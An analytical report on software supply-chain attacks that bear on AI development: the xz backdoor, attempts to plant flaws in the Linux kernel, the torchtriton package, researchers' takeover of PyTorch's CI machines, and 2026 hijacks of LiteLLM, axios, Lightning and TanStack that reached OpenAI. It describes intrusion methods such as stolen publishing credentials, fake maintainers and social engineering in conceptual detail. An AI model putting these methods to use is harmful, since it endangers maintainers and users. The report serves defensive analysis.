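Most of the machines that received the backdoor therefore belonged to developers, testers and enthusiasts. Companies and laboratories generally run the stable versions in the bottom two rows. As far as Przymus and Durieux could establish, nobody used the backdoor against a victim.

The backdoor was discovered weeks before it would have reached Fedora 40, which Red Hat sponsors and which came out in late April 2024. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* gives the same timing for Debian and Red Hat, and other accounts also often describe a very narrow escape. That is less convincing for the systems that companies depend on, because established versions of Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux mostly keep their old libraries and receive only fixes, and the next major versions of both appeared in 2025. By then the change to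 systemd would have closed this route, although an attacker who still controlled xz could have looked for another.

The nearest major target was Ubuntu 24.04, a long-term support version released in April 2024. Many companies run such versions on their servers. AI developers use Ubuntu heavily, and NVIDIA builds its PyTorch containers on it. Even so, a machine managed as conservatively as the one that trained Apertus might not have received the infected library until a year or more after its release.

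Debian withdrew 5.6.1 on the day Freund reported it, and on 30 March it began rebuilding the machines that compile its packages, in case the backdoor had got into them. Other distributions also quickly reverted to earlier versions. But in August 2025 the security company Binarly reported that 12 Debian images with the backdoor were still available on Docker Hub, the largest public collection of ready-made containers. Images that other people had built on top of these brought the total to more than 35. In four cases the infected image was the newest one its publisher offered.

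Binarly's count is surely too low, because Docker Hub holds nearly 12 million repositories and the company checked only a small, hand-picked selection of Debian-based ones. Debian's maintainers declined to remove the old images because they think users should choose current ones. The danger is slight, as Binarly partly concedes, because an attacker would need the private key and network access to a container running a login server, and few containers run one. The finding matters more as evidence about public detection, because some downstream users still had the code more than 16 months after Freund disclosed it.

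### Who was Jia Tan?

Many people immediately concluded that a state was responsible. The operation took nearly two and a half years from first patch to discovery and brought in no income during that time. It used several false identities and kept them free of links to real people. The programmers knew the internals of OpenSSH and of Linux's basic libraries well, and they scattered the public key in tiny pieces through the backdoor's instructions. Intelligence agencies have the money and patience for such work, and a backdoor that only one party can use suits espionage.

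None of this shows that a government was responsible. A criminal group, or a company that sells access to computers, might also want a way into a large share of the world's servers. Either could probably have afforded the labour, since much of it was translations, small fixes and answers to users. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that the care and time involved were "abnormally sophisticated", but that nothing yet indicated state sponsorship.

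Other investigators looked for clues in the times of Jia Tan's commits. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 690 commits, of which 676 carried the time zone of China, the Philippines and parts of Siberia, and 14 carried zones further west. A few more recent entries also seemed to fit the western zones, and from these Colomar guessed that Jia Tan lived in China and worked for an Israeli agency.

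Two days later Colomar withdrew the recent entries as a "red herring", because Jia Tan had reprocessed some of Collin's commits in a way that copied Collin's dates. Colomar did not separately explain the other 14, but they switch between winter and summer time as clocks do in Finland, where Collin lives, so they may have the same origin. Bachmeyer, another participant in the discussion, noted that the mistaken clue had already received a lot of press attention.

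Bachmeyer (2024) looked at the hours of Jia Tan's commits rather than the stated time zones, which anyone can set at will. About 85% of the commits fell between noon and 5 p.m. Coordinated Universal Time, or 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. in China. Without the hurried final months, the figure is about 91%. Bachmeyer read the sharp drop after those hours as an office closing for the day somewhere further west, but called the pattern probably a weak indicator. A simpler explanation is that Jia Tan was a volunteer in East Asia who had a day job and wrote code in the evening, or a professional pretending to be one.

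No government has publicly attributed the operation, and no researcher has shown who was behind it. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (September 2026), which uses xz as a case study, identifies the attacker only by the pseudonym Jia Tan. Collin accuses nobody else in his statement, and he is still working on an article about how the backdoor got into his releases. State sponsorship is a reasonable guess, but the case is not an established example of a state attacking open-source software.

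### What the operation achieved

The operation shows that a stranger can earn the right to publish releases of a package that most Linux systems contain, and then abuse it. This took perhaps a few hours of work a day for a little over two years, which is negligible for a government. It would probably take less work now. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make it easier to produce the believable minor contributions that build a false reputation. Lins and colleagues suggest that bribing an existing maintainer would be even quicker, and recommend better pay for maintainers partly as a defence against bribery.

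Requiring a second signature from someone other than Jia Tan might have stopped the release. But the only other maintainer of xz was Collin, an overworked volunteer who trusted Jia Tan. On 20 March, Collin even proposed listing him as a fellow maintainer of the xz code inside the Linux kernel. The xz case doesn't show whether a patient contributor could have done comparable damage in a project with many reviewers, such as PyTorch.

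The backdoor is also weaker evidence about sabotage than about infiltration. According to Schneier on Security, nobody has seen the code the attackers intended to run through it. An intruder using the backdoor to sabotage a training cluster would first have to reach the cluster's login servers, which many operators shield from the public internet, and then do the damage by other means.

Code that directly corrupts a calculation would leave different traces from the xz backdoor, which was supposed to do nothing until its owner activated it. Freund noticed the backdoor because it made logins measurably slower, but a small numerical error in a training run might not slow the run at all. On the other hand, the error would have to act continually on work that the victim's engineers watch closely, whereas hardly anyone times failed logins. The five weeks that the backdoor went undetected are therefore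 a poor estimate of how long such an error would go undetected.

### Luck and open code

Valsorda's first reaction was that the backdoor "got caught by chance", and he wondered how long it would otherwise have taken. Przymus and Durieux also call the discovery lucky. The case for luck is strong, because Freund happened to be taking measurements sensitive to the delay, on one of the few systems that already had the new library, and he was unusually persistent. If the attackers had made the backdoor's search through the tables faster, he might have had nothing to investigate.

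Nobody found the backdoor by reading the code, so others are wrong to see the episode simply as a success for open source, where anyone can inspect a program. The essential lines were missing from the repository, and the backdoor files that were there looked like random data. Freund's first clue was a slow login, which could also have come from a closed program.

Because xz-utils was open source, Freund could compare the release with its source, trace the library's behaviour and see who had made each change, without a vendor's permission or help. After he published his findings, others analysed the backdoor within days and could review all of Jia Tan's contributions. With a closed product, he could have reported the half-second delay but would have had to rely on the company to investigate it.

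Freund was lucky, but the way Linux distributions release software also made such a discovery more likely. Debian, Fedora and others give new versions to thousands of technically skilled users months or years before users of the stable releases get them. These early users ran xz under different tools and settings, and several noticed faults that the attackers then had to explain away. Had the attackers tested their code better, there would have been fewer faults to notice.

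Automated review could make detecting such attacks less dependent on one curious engineer. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 compared the compiled library in version 5.6.0 with one from before the attack and marked the changes as malicious, but a smaller model judged them benign, working from summaries it had written itself.

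## Attempts to slip bad code into the Linux kernel

Jia Tan had to win over only one overworked volunteer, whereas a stranger's proposed change to the Linux kernel must get past several people before it is released. In 2003 an intruder tried to add a hidden flaw to the kernel, and in 2020 university researchers submitted flawed code as an experiment. None of that code reached a release, but neither attempt was as patient as the xz operation.

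### From an email to a training cluster

Kernel developers still work mainly by email. A contributor sends a proposed change, called a patch, to a public mailing list and to the maintainers of the parts of the kernel it affects. These parts, or subsystems, include memory management, networking and the drivers for particular devices. Other developers comment, the contributor often revises the patch, and a subsystem maintainer accepts or rejects it. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) puts the traffic on the main list at about 1,400 messages a day.

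Maintainers collect accepted patches in their own copies of the kernel. Every nine or ten weeks Torvalds merges these collections into the mainline, the copy from which he makes the main releases. He makes the final decision on what to merge, but he cannot read every change. Version 7.3 alone contained 18,765 changes, by Vaughan-Nichols's count, so he mostly relies on the maintainers to have checked what they send him.

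Greg Kroah-Hartman and a few others then copy fixes from the mainline into stable versions, which they support for a few months, and long-term versions, which they support for years. Distributions base their kernels on one of these versions and add their own changes. Distributions have recently had to move faster, and Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, adopted a two-week update cycle that year because AI tools were finding so many flaws. A new feature may still take years to reach a cautiously managed cluster, but a change that developers regard as a fix can reach older kernels within weeks.

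Some changes get much more scrutiny than others. Just over half of those in version 7.0 named a reviewer, and Corbet found that only 9.4% named a tester. Many people share the reviewing, and none received more than 1.9% of the review credits. In a busy subsystem, several specialists may argue over a patch for weeks. The maintainer of an obscure driver may be the only person who understands its code, in which case their approval alone decides whether a patch is accepted.

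Some code also avoids public discussion. Developers sometimes prepare security fixes in private so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before users can remove it. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) compared accepted changes with the public record and found 12 vulnerabilities this way in seven months. It also found evidence that some maintainers deliberately bypassed the normal process, and argued that such channels could be used to introduce malicious code. An attacker would probably have to be a maintainer or have a maintainer's trust, which takes longer to earn than permission to send a patch.

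### The forged change of 2003

In 2003 Torvalds kept the master copy of the kernel in a system called BitKeeper. For developers who preferred the older system CVS, a program exported each change from the master to a CVS copy. Nobody was supposed to edit that copy directly. In early November someone apparently broke in and added two lines to the CVS copy. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* reported that the intruder had attributed the lines to David Miller, a long-standing kernel developer.

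The lines looked like a check for an invalid combination of options in a function that programs use to wait for other programs. In the programming language C, two equals signs compare values and a single one assigns a value. The intruder had used one where a reader would expect two, so the code made the user the administrator instead of checking whether the user was the administrator. Anyone with an ordinary account on the machine could have taken full control of it.

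The export program detected the change because the two copies no longer matched. Every legitimate change in the CVS copy had a link to its counterpart in BitKeeper, but this one did not. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) quotes Corbet as writing that the changes "stood out immediately".

Larry McVoy, who ran the company behind BitKeeper, knew that somebody had tampered with the copy but had not seen what the two lines did. When another developer suggested on the mailing list that they were a backdoor, McVoy (2003) agreed and replied, "Good eyes, I missed that." A reviewer who came across the same lines in a long patch from a trusted colleague would have had less reason to be suspicious.

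The flaw never appeared in a release, according to Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*, and would not have entered Torvalds's master copy unless someone had copied it back. The intruder didn't face any reviewers, so the episode is little evidence of how well review works and better evidence for comparing copies automatically. The release archive of xz also differed from its public repository, but people expected the two to differ, and no program flagged the change. Git, which Torvalds wrote in 2005 to replace BitKeeper, identifies each version by a fingerprint calculated from its contents and history, which makes secret edits to a copy easier to detect. Nobody has identified the intruder, and probably nobody will, according to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013).

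### The "hypocrite commits" study

Two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, set out to test the kernel's reviewers. They coined the term "hypocrite commit" for a change that seems helpful but introduces a serious flaw. They planned to find places where the kernel already met most of the conditions for a vulnerability, then send a small patch that would fix a minor problem but supply the missing condition. A busy maintainer who did not examine the surrounding code might accept a short, useful-looking patch.

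In August 2020 the researchers sent patches under false names. They said that whenever a maintainer approved a flawed patch by email, they would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one. Their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted, claimed the experiment showed that a malicious contributor could introduce this kind of vulnerability in practice.

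Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, quoting LWN, counts five patches from two invented people. One was an ordinary fix that the researchers had sent from the wrong account. Another was meant to be harmful, but the researchers made a mistake and the patch was valid. The other three contained real flaws. Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* counts four, presumably including the failed attempt. Maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, though not always because they had spotted the planted flaw.

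The affair became public through a separate project at the same university. In April 2021 kernel developers received dubious patches connected with a tool. The tool was meant to identify bugs that other patches had introduced, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. Kroah-Hartman took the patches for another experiment on the maintainers, asked the community to refuse further patches from the university, and began reverting old ones. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of elected kernel developers, soon concluded that the recent patches were probably sent in good faith. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, as the foundation had demanded.

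The board and other kernel developers then re-examined 435 changes from the university's researchers. They judged 349 correct and found 39 that needed repair. Later changes had already fixed the faults in another 25, and the rest were obsolete or irrelevant to the inquiry. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the mainline. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering* (2021) confirmed the findings, except for four patches that a visiting student had sent from a private address. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* says the board also recommended that the university review its patches internally before sending them.

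The board argued that review had worked as intended, because developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. This is a generous reading, since a maintainer who ignores a patch or rejects it for its style has not detected a vulnerability, and a patient attacker could revise the patch and resubmit it. Wu and Lu's claim is also weak, because they never got a flawed patch into the kernel and so could not show how long one would last there.

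Three patches are far too few to measure how often reviewers catch deliberate flaws. If each had a 60% chance of acceptance, all three would still be rejected about one time in sixteen. Even a low chance of acceptance might not protect the kernel much. At 10% per patch, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about two times in three. The experiment also did not imitate a contributor with two years of good work, whose patches reviewers might read with less suspicion.

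The audit of the honest patches covered a larger sample, and its results are less reassuring. Reviewers had originally accepted at least 64 faulty changes, about 15% of those re-examined. Many of the faults were probably minor, and some came from experimental bug-finding tools, so the proportion may not apply to other contributors. But a well-disguised attack would show reviewers as little evidence of ill intent as those patches did.

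### The removal of Russian maintainers

On 18 October 2024 Kroah-Hartman deleted the names of nearly a dozen people with Russian affiliations from the file that lists the kernel's maintainers. According to *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked* (Saran, 2024), he cited "various compliance requirements" and wrote that they could return if they provided enough documentation. He did not say which requirements he meant or what documents would satisfy them.

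Torvalds confirmed the following week that the reason was sanctions. He dismissed many of the critics as Russian trolls, and The Insider reported his reply to them in its headline, *I'm Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?* James Bottomley, another senior developer, gave a fuller explanation on the Linux Kernel Mailing List. Under the legal advice he summarised, people could not be listed as maintainers if their company was on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, was subject to one of its sanctions programmes, or was owned by a company on the list.

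The legal test was therefore based on employer rather than nationality. Open Source Stack Exchange gives the example of Sergey Semin, who had contributed from an address at Baikal Electronics, a sanctioned Russian chip designer, as recently as February 2024. In a farewell message, Semin objected less to the law than to the secrecy, complaining that the notice was vague and that a senior maintainer had refused to tell him the requirements. Bottomley apologised for how the project had handled the removals. Neither he nor Kroah-Hartman accused the removed maintainers of submitting bad code.

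A government worried about sabotage might go further and exclude contributors from a rival country. Judging by the contribution figures, this would probably remove many people who are open about their affiliation and few who hide it. Huawei's staff wrote 291 changes in version 7.0, while people whose employers LWN could not identify wrote 1,666. According to LWN, the unidentified share had risen by almost two percentage points since version 6.19 two months earlier. Corbet links the longer-term growth to a rise in first-time contributors.

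Those figures are based on employers, and the project keeps no record of contributors' nationalities. Email addresses are a poor substitute. Qu classified contributions by address and concluded that independent contributors had written half of the kernel since 2005, but Corbet put their share at 4.2% for version 7.0. The periods differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that many company engineers use personal or kernel.org addresses. A rule that excluded people by address would miss those engineers and any spy who opened a new account.

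The better argument for exclusion is that a state can pressure people who live under its laws. Someone who already maintains part of the kernel is more useful to an intelligence service than a newcomer, and removing that person's authority prevents the service from using it. The service could still bribe a maintainer at an American company or invent a volunteer, as Wu and Lu easily did. Checking identity documents would make false names harder to use, but governments can issue convincing documents and many honest contributors prefer not to supply any.

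The kernel would also lose some useful work if it excluded Huawei. The company made more changes than any other to version 5.10, released in December 2020, according to It's FOSS's *Guess Who Contributed the Most to Linux Kernel 5.10 Development?*. But in *whos writing our software*, Mullins recalls a kernel developer publicly accusing a Huawei engineer of sending trivial changes to improve contribution figures. Easy patches helped Jia Tan build a reputation, but the complaint suggests that a series of them can attract unwanted scrutiny in the kernel.

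### How long ordinary bugs survive

The kernel had grown to 41.6 million lines, including blank lines and comments, by November 2026, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Nobody can watch all of it closely. When developers fix a bug, they often record which earlier change introduced it, so researchers can measure how long it lasted. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) did this for about 125,000 bugs. They lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57% within a year, but 13.5% lasted at least five years and 4.2% at least ten.

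The averages varied with how much attention each part of the kernel received:

| Part of the kernel | Average life of a bug | Relevance to a training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers for CAN, a network used in cars and factories | 4.2 years | Almost none |
| IPv4 networking | 3.6 years | Handles much ordinary network traffic |
| Memory management | 1.8 years | Used by every program |
| GPU drivers | 1.4 years | Important for AMD chips; NVIDIA distributes its driver separately |
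| BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel | 1.1 years | Common in monitoring and security tools |

An attacker who wants to disrupt AI training may gain nothing by targeting the kernel's most neglected code, because a training cluster may never load it. Qu suggests that bugs in GPU drivers and BPF are found sooner because automated tools test that code heavily. How long a bug lasts also depends on its type. Race conditions, which occur only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average and can be very hard to reproduce.

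One of Qu's examples resembles the design of the Minnesota patches but was accidental. In August 2006 a developer fixed a fault that could freeze part of the networking code. The fix removed one line too many, so the kernel sometimes failed to release a piece of memory. This new fault could eventually stop a machine from shutting down its containers properly, and it remained in the kernel until August 2025. The developer who repaired it needed about 20 minutes of continuous stress testing to reproduce it.

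*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that developers corrected most incomplete security fixes within 50 to 200 days, but one spelling mistake in a fix went unnoticed for more than four years.

Serious vulnerabilities appear to last longer than bugs in general. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied 6,464 flaws that the kernel project had listed since February 2024. The median time from a flaw's introduction to its repair in a long-term version was about 5.4 years. It was 3.0 years in version 6.12, the newest they studied, and 7.3 years in version 5.4, the oldest. A flaw's severity made almost no difference to the delay.

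The two medians, 0.7 and 5.4 years, measure different things. Qu counted each repair once, in the mainline, where developers fix many mistakes before the code reaches a long-term version. Przymus and colleagues counted a flaw once for each long-term version in which it appeared, which gives more weight to old and widespread flaws. They warn that their starting dates are approximate, partly because maintainers sometimes combine several patches into one.

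Both studies can count only bugs that somebody has found, so true lifetimes are longer. Qu nevertheless sees improvement, since developers found 69% of known bugs from 2022 within a year and none of those from 2010. Some progress is likely, because automated testing has improved greatly, but the comparison exaggerates it. Developers began recording the origin of bugs systematically only around 2013, so the data omit bugs from 2010 that were fixed promptly. The figure for 2022 will also fall as developers find more of that year's bugs.

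These lifetimes matter to an attacker because production machines are slow to adopt new kernels. About four in ten of the bugs in Qu's data lasted for more than a year, long enough to reach many of those machines. Accidental bugs are an imperfect guide to how long a planted one would last. People would notice a planted flaw that frequently disrupted training sooner than most accidental bugs, but they might never notice one that was triggered only under narrow conditions.

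### The kernel and xz as targets

A flaw in the kernel's common code could reach nearly every AI project in both countries. But even an attacker who had earned a maintainer's trust would not control the release the way Jia Tan controlled xz's. Other people would merge the change, copy it into stable versions and build the distribution kernels, and each of them could compare it with the public record. It would be very hard to get hidden code on the scale of the xz backdoor past all of them.

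The kernel is more vulnerable to a small mistake that looks innocent. If reviewers notice it, the contributor can apologise and send a corrected version, with little harm to a good reputation. The maintainers who rejected the Minnesota patches learned that the flaws were deliberate only when the researchers told them.

Such a mistake would usually be less useful to an attacker than the xz backdoor. In the data of Przymus and colleagues, more than 95% of the flaws with published severity scores required the attacker to have some access to the machine already. An intruder could use one to take over a training server, but only after getting in another way. A planted kernel flaw also needs no private key to exploit, so anyone who discovers it can use it against any unpatched machine, including the attacker's own. A malicious Python package, unlike most kernel flaws, gives the attacker a way in,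 because the victim's engineers install it and run it inside their own programs.

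## Compromises of PyTorch and the packages AI developers install

Since 2022, attackers have several times compromised packages that AI developers install. They usually bypassed code review by claiming an unused package name, tricking a maintainer, or stealing the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that a project uses to publish its releases. In 2026 two of these attacks reached OpenAI. The malicious code mostly stole more credentials, and there is no public evidence that any of it altered a model or slowed a training run.

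### A false package in PyTorch's test builds

PyTorch publishes a test build every night for developers who want new features before the next stable release. In late 2022 these nightly builds needed a copy of Triton, OpenAI's language for writing GPU kernels. PyTorch's engineers called their copy torchtriton and offered it on their own download site, but they had not registered the name on PyPI. Someone else registered it and uploaded a malicious package. PyTorch (2022) explained that pip, Python's standard installer, gave PyPI precedence when both sites offered a package of the same name, so it installed the malicious one.

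The malicious code ran when a program loaded Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. It collected the names of the machine and its user, the private keys for remote logins, and environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep passwords. It also copied up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, skipping large ones. It sent this data out inside DNS queries, the lookups that turn internet names into numerical addresses.

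People who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received the false package. PyTorch's team learned of it on the afternoon of 30 December. The team renamed its copy of Triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. Users of the stable release were not affected because that version did not yet install Triton. As with xz, the people exposed were mostly those who run new software early, and few production machines would have been affected.

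According to the security company Wiz (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders cannot check whether the data was deleted, and the creator could have demonstrated the weakness without copying strangers' private keys.

### Control of PyTorch's release machinery

In August 2023 two security researchers, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, took control of machines that tested PyTorch's code and from there gained the ability to change its releases. Their work showed that an attacker might be able to do as much damage as in the xz case to a project with many reviewers, without having to persuade them.

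PyTorch tests proposed changes automatically, and it ran some of these tests on its own machines. A maintainer had to approve tests for newcomers, but not for anyone who had contributed before. Stawinski and Khan became contributors by fixing a typo in a documentation file. They then submitted a draft change whose tests gave them control of three machines, and they collected credentials that PyTorch's automated processes used.

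These credentials let the researchers edit PyTorch's releases on GitHub, and they added Stawinski's name to the title of version 2.0.1 as proof. Other credentials gave them access to more than 93 PyTorch repositories, including private ones, and administrator rights over several. They also confirmed that they could write to the online storage for finished releases, although they did not know who downloaded from it. They deleted the logs of their first tests to avoid detection.

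The researchers did not publish a malicious release or add code to PyTorch's main branch, the version from which developers prepare releases. They believed they could have added code to that branch by using one automated account to propose a change and another to approve it. Past activity on the project suggested this would work, but they didn't try it. Their demonstration also did not extend to PyPI, where many users get PyTorch. The episode is therefore not an example of tampering that reached PyTorch's users, and SecurityWeek's headline, *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain Compromise*, correctly describes a compromise that could have happened.

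Stawinski and Khan reported the problem to Meta on 9 August 2023. In October Meta told them it considered the problem mitigated, but they disagreed. Meta paid them $5,500 in December. PyTorch added several layers of controls but did not adopt the simplest remedy, requiring approval for every outside contributor's tests. Stawinski and Khan had not studied the new controls closely enough to judge them. There was some reason to doubt the controls, because another researcher had taken over a PyTorch test machine earlier that year and the project had left a similar route open.

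Stawinski and Khan's research suggests that an attack on PyTorch could take less preparation than the attack on xz. Jia Tan did about seventeen months of useful work before making a first xz release, whereas Stawinski and Khan came close to controlling PyTorch's releases after fixing one typo. However, a fake release would not match PyTorch's public source code, and a change to the main branch would stay in the public history, where any of the project's thousands of contributors might read it.

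### How Google controls changes to JAX

Anyone may also propose a change to JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. The contributor signs a legal agreement with Google, and a Google engineer reviews the code. A program then copies the change into Google's internal code store, where the company runs further tests. The change appears in the public GitHub repository only after it has entered the internal store.

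The public repository is therefore nearly a mirror of Google's internal copy. An intruder who took over JAX's GitHub accounts could change what outsiders download from there, but would also have to break into Google's internal systems to change the original. A change made only on GitHub would not match the internal copy, much as the forged Linux change of 2003 did not match the master copy in BitKeeper. The legal agreement adds little security, since an attacker could sign it under a false identity.

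This control doesn't cover everything a JAX user installs. Google distributes JAX through PyPI, so someone who stole the project's publishing credentials could upload a tampered version without touching Google's internal copy. JAX also needs NumPy and other packages that Google doesn't control. Google's own engineers mostly build JAX from the internal copy, so a tampered version on PyPI would mainly harm people outside the company.

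### Five hijacked releases in 2026

Between March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of several widely used packages, including LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning, Axios and TanStack. LiteLLM is a Python library for sending requests to many companies' language models, and PyTorch Lightning provides ready-made training routines for PyTorch. Axios, which JavaScript programs use to communicate over the web, and TanStack, a family of tools for building web applications, are not specific to AI, but AI companies use them too.

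| Release | Attacker | Apparent aim | Time available | How it came to light | Confirmed damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | TeamPCP, an extortion group | Credentials | 2 hours 32 minutes | It froze a developer's computer | About 119,000 downloads; number of thefts unclear |
| axios, 31 March | A North Korea-linked group | Remote access, probably for money | Just under 3 hours | Outside security researchers | At least 135 infected systems; OpenAI replaced a certificate |
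| PyTorch Lightning, 30 April | Unconfirmed; someone claimed it for TeamPCP | Credentials | Reportedly 42 minutes | Outside security researchers | Number of victims unclear |
| TanStack, 11 May | Possibly TeamPCP | Credentials | At least 20 minutes | An outside researcher | Credentials stolen from OpenAI; a ransom incident at Grafana Labs |
| LiteLLM, 21 October | Unknown | Credentials and remote control | Less than a day | Unclear | Number of victims unclear |

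The axios attack has the firmest link to a state. In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Google analysts Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a group that Google calls UNC1069. The malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before, and the attackers' server had connections to a network address from the group's earlier operations. The analysts describe the group as financially motivated, so the attack is poor evidence that North Korea wanted to hold back American AI. The malware checked whether it was running on Windows, macOS or Linux, but that check would not show whether the computer belonged to an AI laboratory.

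The evidence linking TeamPCP to these attacks is uneven. Larsen and colleagues attribute the March attack on LiteLLM to the group without qualification. For Lightning, there is only a claim posted under the group's name, which Costa warns in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* could be opportunism or a false flag. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket suspects the group in the TanStack attack too.

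### How the attackers gained the right to publish

The March attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for flaws. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers had redirected Trivy users to a malicious release five days earlier. This release apparently captured the credentials LiteLLM used to publish to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the attackers then uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process and leaving its public source code clean.

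The axios attackers deceived its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, who described their approach in a post-mortem that Solar Designer copied to a security mailing list. It began about two weeks before the malicious release. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a convincing workspace on the chat service Slack, with fake colleagues. During a video meeting, he got a message that something on his computer was out of date. The supposed update gave the attackers control of the computer and, through it, of the account that published axios.

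The axios attackers gained release rights in a small fraction of the time Jia Tan took to gain them for xz, and axios is a far more visible package, with over 100 million weekly downloads of its current version. But the attackers kept their release rights for only a few hours, while Jia Tan had release rights to xz for about a year.

Lightning AI, the company behind PyTorch Lightning, had not established how the attackers got in when it last updated its advisory on 12 May, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026). Costa found that whoever built the false releases used a different version of Python from the project's usual one. The releases had no counterpart on GitHub, and the attackers published only one of the three packages that the project normally releases together. This suggests that somebody used valid credentials from another computer. The second false version lacked debugging messages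 that were in the first, which Costa takes as a sign that a person was adjusting the malware by hand.

The TanStack attackers exploited flaws in the project's automated workflows to publish through its genuine release process, under what Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) calls a trusted identity. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The same wave of attacks produced a malicious version of the official Python package of Mistral AI, a French model developer.

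In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the bad version, according to the company. LiteLLM had rebuilt that pipeline after March with isolated environments and stricter checks, and the attacker had to defeat several independent controls. A user who checked the signature would have found it valid, as with xz. Comparing a release with its official origin therefore works well against an attacker who has only stolen a publishing password, but poorly if the attacker controls the official process.

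### What reached OpenAI

OpenAI signs its Mac applications with a digital certificate so that a Mac can confirm who made them. On 31 March, the automated workflow that signs them downloaded and ran the malicious version of axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the workflow had access to the certificate, but that the malware had "likely not" stolen it, partly because of the order in which the steps ran. The company replaced the certificate anyway. A thief could have used the old certificate to make fake applications look like ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

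OpenAI traced the problem to its own configuration. The workflow fetched one component by a movable label instead of a fixed version, and installed new packages without requiring them to reach a minimum age. The company began introducing a minimum age and other protections across its machines, but had not finished when the TanStack attack came six weeks later.

The TanStack malware infected the computers of two OpenAI employees who did not yet have the new settings. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware got into some of the internal source-code repositories the employees could access and stole a limited amount of credential material. Those repositories held signing certificates for several OpenAI products, so OpenAI replaced certificates again and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their applications.

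After both incidents, OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its intellectual property or altered its software. An outside forensic firm helped with each investigation, but the findings are still OpenAI's own, and outsiders cannot repeat the work. OpenAI did not mention training clusters in either statement. The confirmed harm consists of stolen credentials, replaced certificates and staff time. OpenAI also temporarily restricted the deployment of new code after the TanStack attack, so the theft slightly slowed some of its work, though the attackers probably did not intend this.

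Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, faced a ransom incident after the TanStack attack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders had got no further than the company's GitHub environment.

### Why the thefts came to light quickly

A bug in the malware exposed the March attack on LiteLLM. The malware ran whenever Python started and then started Python again, so it kept multiplying until a developer named McMahon's computer ran out of memory. He traced the fault to LiteLLM and published his findings. Trend Micro, a security company, attributes the discovery to the attackers' sloppy programming. Slow logins exposed the xz attack in a similar way, and in both cases better-tested code might have gone undetected for longer.

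The LiteLLM compromise probably would not have lasted long, because other people were examining the package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 13 user reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI's staff quarantined the package 72 minutes after that first report. The attackers also hijacked telnyx, a package for a telephone service, which PyPI's system quarantined automatically after trusted researchers reported it.

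PyPI says the bad versions of LiteLLM were available for two and a half hours, which is more plausible than LiteLLM's own figure of about 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions alone. It estimates that people ordinarily install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would come to only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines, more than three times the number of downloads. Some pipelines may have shared a downloaded copy, but the figure probably also includes many that were exposed but didn't run the malware.

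Outside researchers warned of the axios compromise about 40 minutes after the first malicious release. The attackers used Saayman's account to delete the warnings from the project's GitHub page. Another maintainer noticed but could not block the compromised account because it had higher permissions, Datadog Security Labs reports. The maintainer contacted npm, the JavaScript package registry, which removed the releases at 03:15 UTC, just under three hours after the first had appeared.

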